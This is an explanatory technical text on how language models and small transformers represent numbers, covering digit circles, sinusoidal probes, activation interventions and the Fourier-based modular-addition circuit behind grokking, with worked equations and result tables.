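Errors of exactly 10 or 100 don't show how a model stores numbers, since a forgotten carry would also produce them. But they also occur in tasks with no digits in the input. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, had models count long rows of identical symbols. On rows too long for gemini-3.7-flash to count reliably, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. It made the same error when answering in English words, so the error doesn't come from writing out the final digits. It may still come from the reasoning text that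 the model writes before it answers.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva then trained a circular probe for each digit position and repeated this in many bases. They counted a reading as correct only if every digit was right.

| Base | Digits in 2,000 | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, average | Llama, best layer | Mistral, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 16% | 13% | 24% | 28% |
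| 5 | 5 | 67% | 72% | 84% | 98% |
| 9 | 4 | 7% | 8% | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 4 | 91% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| 11 | 4 | 8% | 12% | 12% | 29% |
| One circle for all 2,000 | – | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | 3% |

Base 2 is at a disadvantage because it needs up to 11 correct digits. If errors were independent, its 16% overall accuracy would mean about 85% accuracy on each digit. Bases 9 and 11 are fairer to compare with base 10, since 2,000 has four digits in all three, and they score far lower than base 10. The good score for base 5 fits the Fourier spikes at periods 5 and 10 that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL.

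In the last row, a single circle holds all 2,000 numbers. Neighbours are 0.18 degrees apart instead of 36, so the probe must find the angle to within 0.09 degrees. A magnitude direction has the same problem.

The digit probes also worked on number words, though less well. Levy and Geva trained them only on numerals, yet at the best layer the probes correctly read 68.6% of the words "zero" to "fifty" from Llama's hidden states. The probes must therefore respond to something more general than the numeral's token.

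### Why a straight-line readout fails

How badly linear regression does on digits spaced around a circle can be calculated exactly. Suppose a vector holds the digit $d$ only as a point on a circle, at an angle of $36d$ degrees. A regression probe can then use only the cosine, the sine and a constant. Over the ten digits the cosine and sine are uncorrelated and both average zero, so least squares gives each weight separately:

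$$\frac{2}{10}\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\cos(36d) = -1 \qquad \frac{2}{10}\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\sin(36d) \approx -3.08$$

The constant is the average digit, 4.5, and the best possible regression is

$$\hat{y} = 4.5 - \cos(36d) - 3.08\,\sin(36d)$$

| Digit | Angle | Regression output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 3.50 |
| 1 | 36° | 1.88 |
| 2 | 72° | 1.26 |
| 3 | 108° | 1.88 |
| 4 | 144° | 3.50 |
| 5 | 180° | 5.50 |
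| 6 | 216° | 7.12 |
| 7 | 252° | 7.74 |
| 8 | 288° | 7.12 |
| 9 | 324° | 5.50 |

The variance of the outputs is $(1^2 + 3.08^2)/2 \approx 5.24$ and that of the digits is 8.25, so the regression explains about 63% of the variance, mostly by separating 0–4 from 5–9. But after rounding, only one digit is right, which is 4 if halves round up or 5 if they round down.

A circular probe and a linear classifier both read the same ten points without error. The classifier succeeds because the points are the corners of a convex polygon. If each digit's weights are the direction of its corner, the point for 3 gives a weighted sum of 1 for class 3, 0.81 for classes 2 and 4, and less for the rest.

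Real networks often store digits on more than one wave, which makes regression more accurate. In the multiplication network in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), the digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2 describe this shape. Regression on these three waves could explain at most 84% of the variance, and adding waves with periods of 3⅓ and 2.5 would make it exact. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues saw the same effect with years in word embeddings in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), where a linear probe became more precise as they gave it more of the short waves.

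### Flipping a digit

To test whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and changed one digit of 375 inside the network. Flipping the signs of both coordinates of a point on a circle moves it 180 degrees, which adds 5 to the digit (subtracting 10 if the result is above 9). Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should therefore make the model answer 325. They repeated the test at layer 3 for every number from 0 to 999 and each digit position.

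The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. In 47–50% of cases the answer was close, for instance with the changed digit off by one. That standard is loose for the hundreds digit, because about a fifth of all numbers up to 999 lie within 100 of the target. The exact matches are better evidence, since moving the hidden state along a magnitude direction instead produced the intended number less than 1% of the time, and a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time.

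So the circles affect the answer, but the intervention usually failed to produce the intended number. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also store the number in other forms, or may already have moved some of the information elsewhere by layer 3. They also had to make the reversed component 19 times its normal size, which created hidden states unlike any the model normally produces. This was the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number.

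Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, later changed several waves at once in Llama 3.1 8B. For "What is four months after March?" the model internally adds 4 and 3. When they set the waves at layer 18 to values for a sum of 6 instead of 7, the model's answers shifted from July toward June. They too had to exaggerate the waves, by a factor of ten. They had trained their probes on ordinary additions, not questions about months, so the probes are less likely to have picked up some accident of the prompts.

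### A probe built from waves

Kadlčík and colleagues tried to read the whole number at once from the embedding table of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, all of which have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. They compared four probes. Two of them output a value, which the researchers round to the nearest integer:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b \qquad f_{\text{log}}(\mathbf{x}) = e^{\,\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b} - 1$$

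The other two give each of the 1,000 integers a score and pick the highest:

$$f_{\sin}(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\mathbf{S})^{\top}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x}) \qquad f_{\text{bin}}(\mathbf{x}) = (\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}\mathbf{B})^{\top}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})$$

$\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$ compresses the embedding to 100 values. $\mathbf{S}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ are fixed tables that describe every integer. $\mathbf{B}$ lists its binary digits, and $\mathbf{S}$ lists the values of a set of sine and cosine waves at that integer. $\mathbf{W}_{\text{out}}$ turns each description into 100 values, and the score measures how well these match the compressed embedding.

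Unlike an ordinary classifier, the sinusoidal probe can identify a number that was missing from its training data, such as 375. It learns only how the embeddings represent sinusoidal waves, and a fixed table, calculated from a formula, supplies the wave values for 375.

A stripped-down version shows how this works. Suppose $\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}$ recovers the cosine and sine of the true number $n$ at periods 10, 100 and 1,000, and the probe compares them directly with those of each candidate $m$. The score is

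$$\cos\frac{2\pi(n-m)}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi(n-m)}{100} + \cos\frac{2\pi(n-m)}{1000}$$

which is 3 when $m = n$. For 375 the next-best candidates are 374, 376, 365, 385, 275 and 475, all with scores of about 2.81. If noise causes an error, the likeliest results are therefore numbers that are off by exactly 1, 10 or 100, much like Llama's mistakes in addition.

These waves also make it harder to say what Levy and Geva's tens-digit probe reads. On a wave of period 100, the numbers 370 to 379 run from 252 to 284.4 degrees. Rotating the wave back by 16.2 degrees puts all ten within 18 degrees of the 7 on a digit circle, so a circular probe could read the tens digit even if the vector had no separate circle for it. The margin at 370 and 379 would be only 1.8 degrees, so a little noise would cause errors there.

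The sinusoidal probe beat the other three in almost every case and was nearly perfect on every model but one. In Llama 3 1B, it decoded only four of the 1,000 embeddings incorrectly, those for 0, 4, 977 and 999. It had zero accuracy on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, which rules out the objection that it is flexible enough to fit anything.

The exception is OLMo 2 32B, whose number embeddings show little of the wave pattern. Yet it gets only 0.05% of addition questions wrong, fewer than the smaller OLMo 2 models do. Accurate arithmetic evidently doesn't require clean waves in the embedding table. The model may store numbers there in a form that none of the four probes decodes well, or it may build the waves in later layers.

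### Repairing four embeddings

If a model relies on the waves, numbers with irregular embeddings should cause more errors. Kadlčík and colleagues found that the share of addition errors involving a number the probe had misread ranged from 1% in Llama 3 3B to 41% in OLMo 2 13B. These figures need a baseline, because a model with many misread numbers will have them in many questions. In Llama 3 1B, the only misread number within the range used for addition is 4, which appears in about 0.4% of the questions but 4.6% of the errors. Subtraction shows no such link, with a misread number in about 0.6% of the questions and 0.4% of the errors.

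They then repaired the four embeddings in Llama 3 1B by holding the probe fixed and adjusting each embedding by gradient descent until it fitted the pattern of the others. In additions with one of the four numbers as an input or answer, errors fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and in multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. Most of the errors remained, and Kadlčík and colleagues call the scale of the experiment anecdotal.

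The gain also may not come from the waves alone, since gradient descent can change other parts of an embedding. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, training Llama 3.1 8B to form more regular number circles, without training it on the answers, raised its accuracy on month questions from 36.3% to 73.3%. But copying only the improved circles into the original model raised accuracy to just 37.3%, so most of the benefit came from other changes made during training.

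### Numbers in ordinary text

Embeddings and bare numerals are easy cases. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, collected hidden states for numbers in about 700,000 real texts, including recipes, legal documents, maths problems and medical codes. They also changed the probe. Instead of mixing waves from a fixed table, it assigns one wave to each of its internal values and learns that wave's frequency $f_k$, phase $\phi_k$ and strength $a_k$:

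$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_k a_k \sin(f_k n + \phi_k)\,(\mathbf{W}_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})_k$$

In six models, both the fixed and learned versions exactly identified more than 90% of unseen numbers at most layers. Accuracy was lowest at the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B could usually read numbers from the others, largely because the residual stream carries the number forward with little change.

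Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained only on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary text. Yuchi and colleagues saw a similar weakness in magnitude probes, so the problem isn't specific to one way of storing numbers.

The new probe could also read long numbers, which occupy several tokens. It recovered the previous three-digit group from the hidden state at the last token 99% of the time. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, and was near zero for a group five tokens back.

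Štefánik and colleagues call the wave pattern almost perfectly universal. In eight models, the 63 strongest frequencies in the number embeddings were the same, while the embeddings of other tokens agreed less. They chose 63 because it was the largest count that gave perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little. All eight models have one token for each integer up to 999, and they excluded models above 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B, the known exception.

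The method extends to other ordered words. When trained on eleven months, the new probe identified the one left out in 11 of 12 cases in every model. For days of the week, it got 6 of 7 right. It always missed the first item, even when the researchers reversed the list. They suspect the probe cannot read the value zero.

They also tried to correct wrong answers by moving hidden states toward the wave pattern for the right one. With the best settings, this fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. The researchers had to supply the right answer, so the result shows that later layers can use the pattern but doesn't show that the model had found the answer itself.

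### Why store digits

Levy and Geva suggest that storing a number as separate digits protects it against noise. If a model stores 120 as a single quantity, an error of 1% can turn it into 121, while the same small error in each digit changes none of them. When the ten digits are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring digits are 0.62 apart, so any shift smaller than 0.31 leaves the digit readable. With 1,000 numbers on the same circle, the limit is about 0.003. Three circles, one per digit, therefore tolerate about 100 times as much noise as one circle for the whole number, and need only four more dimensions.

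Engineers have designed codes that store numbers as angles. In the code that Zhou, Fu and colleagues describe in *FNE*, the first two entries for 18 give its angle on a wave of period 10 (288 degrees), and the next two give its angle on a wave of period 100 (64.8 degrees). The decoder reads each digit by finding the closest match. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) also identifies this matching as a source of robustness to noise.

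Noise doesn't explain why the base is 10, however, since nine or eleven positions on a circle would work about as well. Levy and Geva suggest that models often need decimal digits because numbers in the training text are in base 10. Networks also don't always learn a code that would be useful to them. Fu and colleagues could read the units digit from a small model's embeddings with 84% accuracy when it was trained on nine-digit addition, but with only 11% accuracy, about chance, when it was trained on three-digit addition instead.

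Karkada and colleagues offer a rival explanation, in which the waves come from word statistics and need not serve any calculation. Word embeddings reflect how often words occur near each other, and for two months this depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that when co-occurrence depends only on distance around a cycle, the main directions of variation in the embeddings are sines and cosines. Their theory also predicts waves for numbers, which lie on a line rather than a cycle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry.

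This accounts well for long waves, but less well for digits. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence fades roughly exponentially with distance, which gives a wave of frequency $k$ a strength of

$$a_k = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly co-occurrence fades. Shorter waves are always weaker in this formula, so it predicts no spike at period 10. For that, numbers with the same last digit would have to occur together more often than their distance predicts. Round numbers in text might well do so. The two explanations are compatible, since a pattern that comes from word statistics can still be useful for exact arithmetic, and training can then strengthen it.

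### Size and digits in one vector

In simplified form, a vector that holds both the size of the number $n$ and its angle on several circles is

$$\mathbf{x}_n = \mathbf{u}\log n + \sum_T \left(\mathbf{p}_T\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T} + \mathbf{q}_T\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the magnitude direction and each pair $\mathbf{p}_T, \mathbf{q}_T$ spans the plane of one circle. If all these directions are perpendicular, a probe along $\mathbf{u}$ reads the logarithm and the waves have no effect on it. A circular probe in one of the planes reads the angle, and the size has no effect on that. Combining a straight direction with a circle gives a helix, a shape that other researchers have found in language models.

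The directions need not be exactly perpendicular, because a probe can weight them to cancel the overlap as long as no direction is a linear combination of the others. The line between size and angle is also not sharp. A cosine with a period of 2,000 falls steadily as the number increases from 0 to 1,000, so a regression probe could use it as a magnitude direction within that range.

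## How a small network solves modular addition with waves

The waves in a language model's number vectors may come from word statistics and serve no calculation. In one kind of small network, however, researchers can follow the waves all the way from the input to the answer. The network learns nothing except modular addition. Given two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$, it has to output

$$(a + b) \bmod p$$

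which is the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. A clock face works this way with $p = 12$: five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer on this task with $p = 113$. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, and its input is three tokens: $a$, $b$ and an equals sign. Each number is a single token with an embedding of 128 values. At the equals sign, the network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, and its answer is the one with the highest score. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

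### Grokking

On tasks like this, a network can answer every training question correctly long before it can answer any others. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this delayed learning and named it grokking. The paper's most extreme example is division mod 97, with half of all questions in the training set. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved for the first 100,000 and took almost a million to catch up.

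Such long delays occur when training data is scarce. When Nanda and colleagues used 60% or more of the questions for training, the network generalised immediately. With 30%, test accuracy rose only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

From the outside, the network appears to memorise the training set, make no progress for a long time and then find the rule by chance. To check whether this is what happens, Nanda and colleagues first had to work out what the trained network computes.

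### The algorithm

The network works with waves of a few frequencies. A wave of frequency $k$ completes $k$ turns over the 113 numbers, so its period is $113/k$. With $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$, the embedding turns each input into the values

$$\cos(\omega_k a),\quad \sin(\omega_k a),\quad \cos(\omega_k b),\quad \sin(\omega_k b)$$

so on circle $k$, the number $a$ is at angle $\theta_a = \omega_k a$ and $b$ is at angle $\theta_b = \omega_k b$. The attention heads and the MLP then multiply these values together and combine the products according to the angle-addition identities:

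$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\omega_k(a+b)) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

Adding angles takes care of the remainder automatically, because an extra 113 in the sum is exactly $k$ full turns.

The last step compares the sum with every candidate answer $c$. The output weights contain the cosine and sine of the candidate's angle, $\theta_c = \omega_k c$, as fixed values, so the network only needs a weighted sum to get

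$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c)) = \cos\theta_c\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) + \sin\theta_c\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)$$

The score for $c$ adds up these cosines over the frequencies, each with some strength $\alpha_k$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$$

For the right answer $c$, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1, while for a wrong answer the cosines differ and partly cancel. The simplified sinusoidal probe for reading 375 from an embedding used a score of the same form, with the number itself in place of $a+b$.

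### A worked example: 5 + 4 mod 7

With $p = 7$ and frequency 1, each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. The first identity gives

$$\cos(\omega_1 \cdot 9) = (-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22$$

and the second gives a sine of 0.97. These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, which is two steps around the circle. The sum is therefore 2, as it should be, since 9 leaves a remainder of 2.

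The scores for all seven candidates, with every strength set to 1, are:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer, but its margin over the closest candidates, 1 and 3, is only 0.38. Frequency 2 alone has the same margin over its closest candidates, 5 and 6. Using both frequencies raises the margin to 1.60, because the candidates closest to the answer on one circle are far from it on the other.

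### Why one wave is not enough for 113

On a single circle of 113 numbers, the neighbours of the right answer are only 3.2 degrees away, and the margin is

$$1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{113} \approx 0.0015$$

A higher frequency doesn't separate the right answer from the other numbers any better. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that its peaks are sharper, but there are more of them. Because 113 is prime, the numbers occupy the same 113 evenly spaced points on the circle at every frequency, but in a different order. At frequency 14, the right answer's neighbours on the circle are the numbers 8 above and 8 below it, since $14 \times 8 = 112$, one step short of a full turn.

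The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal strengths, these give the following scores for the right answer and for three wrong ones:

| Frequency | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
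| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 35 rules out the answer that is off by 8 but not the one off by 16. The answer off by 16 loses mainly because of frequencies 52 and 41, and it is still the runner-up, 2.41 behind the correct answer.

The size of the margin matters because the network exponentiates its scores to get probabilities, so a small margin means an uncertain answer. With a single wave, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 1,560 to get the same margin. That takes large weights, but training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found trained networks that use a single frequency, but only rarely and at unusual training settings.

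### How the network multiplies

The products in the angle-addition identities are the hard part, since most of what a network does is weighted addition. Attention is one exception. An attention head at the equals sign multiplies the information from $a$ by one weight and the information from $b$ by another, and the two weights add up to almost exactly 1. Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on $a$ is itself a wave. Leaving out its sine terms, it is

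$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha\left(\cos(\omega_k a) - \cos(\omega_k b)\right)$$

If the head passes on the cosine from each position, its output is

$$A\cos(\omega_k a) + (1-A)\cos(\omega_k b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\cos(\omega_k a) + \cos(\omega_k b)\right) + \alpha\left(\cos(\omega_k a) - \cos(\omega_k b)\right)^2$$

Expanding the square gives the term $-2\alpha\cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b)$, one of the products the identities need. Two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. In the other two, the product terms cancel, and the heads mainly amplify the waves from the embedding. The MLP therefore forms the products for the other three frequencies.

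Each MLP neuron adds up its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' outputs contain the right products. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the earlier work did not explain how ReLU creates these products.

Squaring a sum multiplies its terms together, because $(x+y)^2$ contains $2xy$. ReLU can be written as $(x + |x|)/2$, and $|x|$ is symmetric around zero, like $x^2$. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested whether the network relies on this symmetric part. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition mod 23, then swapped ReLU for other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|x|$, $x^2$ or $x^4$, but fell to about 4%, no better than chance, with $x$ or $x^3$, which have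 no symmetric part. Yip and colleagues worked out the details for the "pizza" circuit, a variant with fixed attention whose neurons together approximate an integral that equals a wave in $a+b-c$.

### The evidence in the weights

Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the embedding table over the 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of those six, which they call the key frequencies. The weights from the MLP neurons to the scores are even more concentrated in a few frequencies. A cosine and a sine at each of the five key frequencies, ten directions in all, reproduce these weights with an error below 0.55%.

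Each of the ten directions works like a probe that is already part of the network. When Nanda and colleagues read the MLP along the direction for $\cos(\omega_{14}c)$, they got

$$44.6\cos(\omega_{14}a)\cos(\omega_{14}b) - 43.6\sin(\omega_{14}a)\sin(\omega_{14}b)$$

The two coefficients are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as the identity requires. A single wave in $a+b$ explained 93.2% of the variance along this direction and up to 98.2% along the others. For the final scores, fitting only the five strengths $\alpha_k$ to all 1.4 million values (113 scores for each of 12,769 questions) explained 95% of the variance.

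Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the trained network to test whether it depends on the waves, since a good fit doesn't show that it does. They measured the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A network that gives all 113 answers the same probability has a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
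| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with products of waves at one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cosines and sines of $a+b$ in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove all but the key frequencies from the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than a uniform guess, while removing everything else improved it. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, but deleting any other frequency did not raise it. This evidence is much stronger than that for the digit circles in Llama 3 8B, where Levy and Geva's interventions produced the intended number at most 15% of the time.

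Four more runs from different random starts gave similar results, each with its own three or four key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues conclude that, among the networks they trained with weight decay, all those that generalised use some version of the algorithm. The fit is looser in some of them, such as a network trained on 80% of the questions, where the sum of cosines explained only 64% of the variance in the scores. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not have embeddings with just a few strong frequencies.

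Other kinds of network learn similar solutions. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found embeddings dominated by a few frequencies in a transformer and two MLPs trained on addition mod 97, although it ran each only once. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in an image generator whose inputs and outputs are pictures of numbers.

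### Weights from a formula

If the explanation is right, it should be possible to write down weights that solve the task without any training. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a two-layer network whose hidden neurons square their input. A neuron with frequency $k$ computes $(\cos A + \cos B)^2$, where

$$A = \frac{2\pi k}{p}a + \varphi_1 \qquad B = \frac{2\pi k}{p}b + \varphi_2$$

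and the phases $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ shift the two waves. Multiplying out the square gives

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2A + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos 2B + \cos(A-B) + \cos(A+B)$$

Only the last term depends on the sum $a+b$. The neuron's output weight for candidate $c$ is another wave, $\cos(2\pi kc/p + \varphi_3)$. Multiplying it by the last term gives, among other things,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(a+b-c) + \varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - \varphi_3\right)$$

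Gromov chooses $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ at random for each neuron and sets $\varphi_3 = \varphi_1 + \varphi_2$. The phases then drop out of this term, and every neuron contributes a wave that peaks at the right answer. The other terms keep a random phase, so they cancel when there are enough neurons. The formula's accuracy rises as the network gets wider and eventually reaches 100%.

Gromov's formula uses every frequency. For $p = 113$, the 56 cosines add up to 56 at the right answer and exactly −0.5 at every other number, a margin of 56.5.

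When Gromov trained such networks, their weights became periodic, and $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 - \varphi_3$ was close to zero in most neurons. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula did, because training can adjust the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they would with random phases. Yip and colleagues object that weights with roughly one frequency per neuron do not prove that a trained network follows the formula, but later results support Gromov. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) reports that in a transformer trained on addition mod 59, the input to the MLP neurons is almost exactly the sum of two waves in Gromov's formula.

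The formula also explains a side effect that He and colleagues describe. In their network both numbers pass through the same weights, so $\varphi_1 = \varphi_2$ and $\varphi_3 = 2\varphi_1$. The phases then also drop out of the $\cos 2A$ and $\cos 2B$ terms, which creates false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$. For 5 + 4 mod 7, these would be at 3 and 1. He and colleagues proved that when a network uses all frequencies equally, the false peaks are half as high as the true one, so the network still outputs the right answer.

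### What happens during the delay

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they looked for them at earlier stages of training using two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss after removing everything except the key waves from the scores, which shows how good the wave algorithm is by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training questions after removing only the key waves, which shows how well the network does from memory, without the algorithm.

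For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was switching to waves even for questions it had already memorised. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and test loss suddenly dropped. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay was removing the memorised answers, which had outweighed the waves' contribution on new questions. So the wave algorithm had been forming for thousands of epochs before test accuracy improved.

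*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely for grokking, but that the measures usually depend on analyzing the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also say that they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

A probe can detect the same hidden progress without using the key frequencies. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks on addition mod 31. At many points during training, they fitted a separate linear readout to the hidden neurons, using only the training questions. In all 20 runs, this readout reached 90% accuracy on unseen questions more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. A successful probe for $(a+b) \bmod p$ therefore doesn't show that the network can already give that answer.

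Over the same period, the share of the variation in the hidden neurons that depends only on $a+b$ rose from about 2% to 12%. In an ideal network with squaring neurons, the share is only 40%, because most of the variation comes from the terms in $2A$, $2B$ and $A-B$.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that grokking only sharpens an algorithm the network already has. Networks trained on data with many wrong labels reached just 0.40% accuracy. When the researchers extracted the phases from these networks' weights and put them into an idealised network, it reached 95.8%. This shows that the phases contained useful structure, but not that the original networks had a working algorithm, because the researchers supplied the rest of the idealised network themselves.

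Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained didn't grok without weight decay or dropout, but Gromov's did, with plain gradient descent and a different loss function. Power and colleagues also used no weight decay in their million-step example. Weight decay generally makes grokking happen sooner and with less data.

### What a linear probe can read at each stage

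| Stage | Readable with a weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Embedding of $a$ | $\cos(\omega_k a)$ and $\sin(\omega_k a)$ at the key frequencies |
| Equals sign, after attention | the same for both $a$ and $b$, and some of their products |
| MLP neurons | $\cos(\omega_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(\omega_k(a+b))$ |
| Scores | the answer, as the highest of 113 values |

A linear readout can't recover the sum until the network has formed the products, even though both numbers are present. Suppose the vector at the equals sign is just a vector for $a$ plus a vector for $b$. Any weighted sum of its entries is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$. But for any fixed $a$, the average of $\cos(\omega_k(a+b))$ over all values of $b$ is zero, and likewise for any fixed $b$ over all values of $a$. The best linear regression over the full set of questions therefore explains none of the variance in this cosine.

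Exoo and colleagues saw this in a transformer that solves problems such as "b = 17, b + 19", where it first has to look up the value of a variable. The vector that enters the last MLP is almost exactly the sum of two vectors, one for each number. Linear probes for the answer failed on this vector but succeeded after the MLP. The change is less abrupt in Nanda and colleagues' network, because two attention heads have already formed products at two of the frequencies.

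### Why there is no number line

The embedding of $a$ determines its value exactly, but a linear regression probe for that value would fail almost completely on held-out numbers. For a prime $p$, the share of the variance in $a$ that a regression can explain from the waves at a set of frequencies is

$$R^2 = \frac{6}{p^2-1}\sum_k \frac{1}{\sin^2(\pi k/p)}$$

A linear readout of the waves at the five key frequencies explains about 0.6% of the variance in the number. Their periods range from 2.2 to 8.1, so each wave repeats many times between 0 and 112 and carries almost no information about size. A single wave of frequency 1 would explain 61%, close to the 63% for ten digits on a circle.

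A circular probe could still read $a$ from just one of the five circles. At frequency 14, $a$ is $14a \bmod 113$ steps around the circle. Multiplying the number of steps by 105 and taking the remainder mod 113 recovers $a$, because $14 \times 105$ leaves a remainder of 1. The probe must find the angle to within 1.6 degrees.

The training data doesn't show which numbers are large. Power and colleagues stress that the network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols and never sees them in decimal notation. Multiplying every number in the data by 14, mod 113, would keep all the sums correct, because $14a + 14b = 14(a+b)$, but the symbol for 1 would now stand for 14. The data fits both labelings equally well, along with the other 110 that come from different multipliers, and each labeling puts the symbols in a different order.

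Power and colleagues give another example, multiplication mod 97 without zero. Every nonzero remainder mod 97 is a power of one particular number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. The task is therefore the same as addition mod 96 with the symbols renamed. A network that learned it with waves would arrange the numbers by exponent rather than by size.

A number line would also make the calculation harder. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* compares addition along a line to a slide rule. On a line, 112 and 0 are at opposite ends, although 112 + 1 is 0 in this task. Adding two positions can give a sum as large as 224, so the network would need a further step to subtract 113 from sums above 112.

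## Why networks settle on different frequencies and circuits

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely adds mod 113 using waves of frequency 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) reports that a recurrent network trained on the same task uses frequencies 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. The two networks have no frequency in common, though both answer every question correctly.

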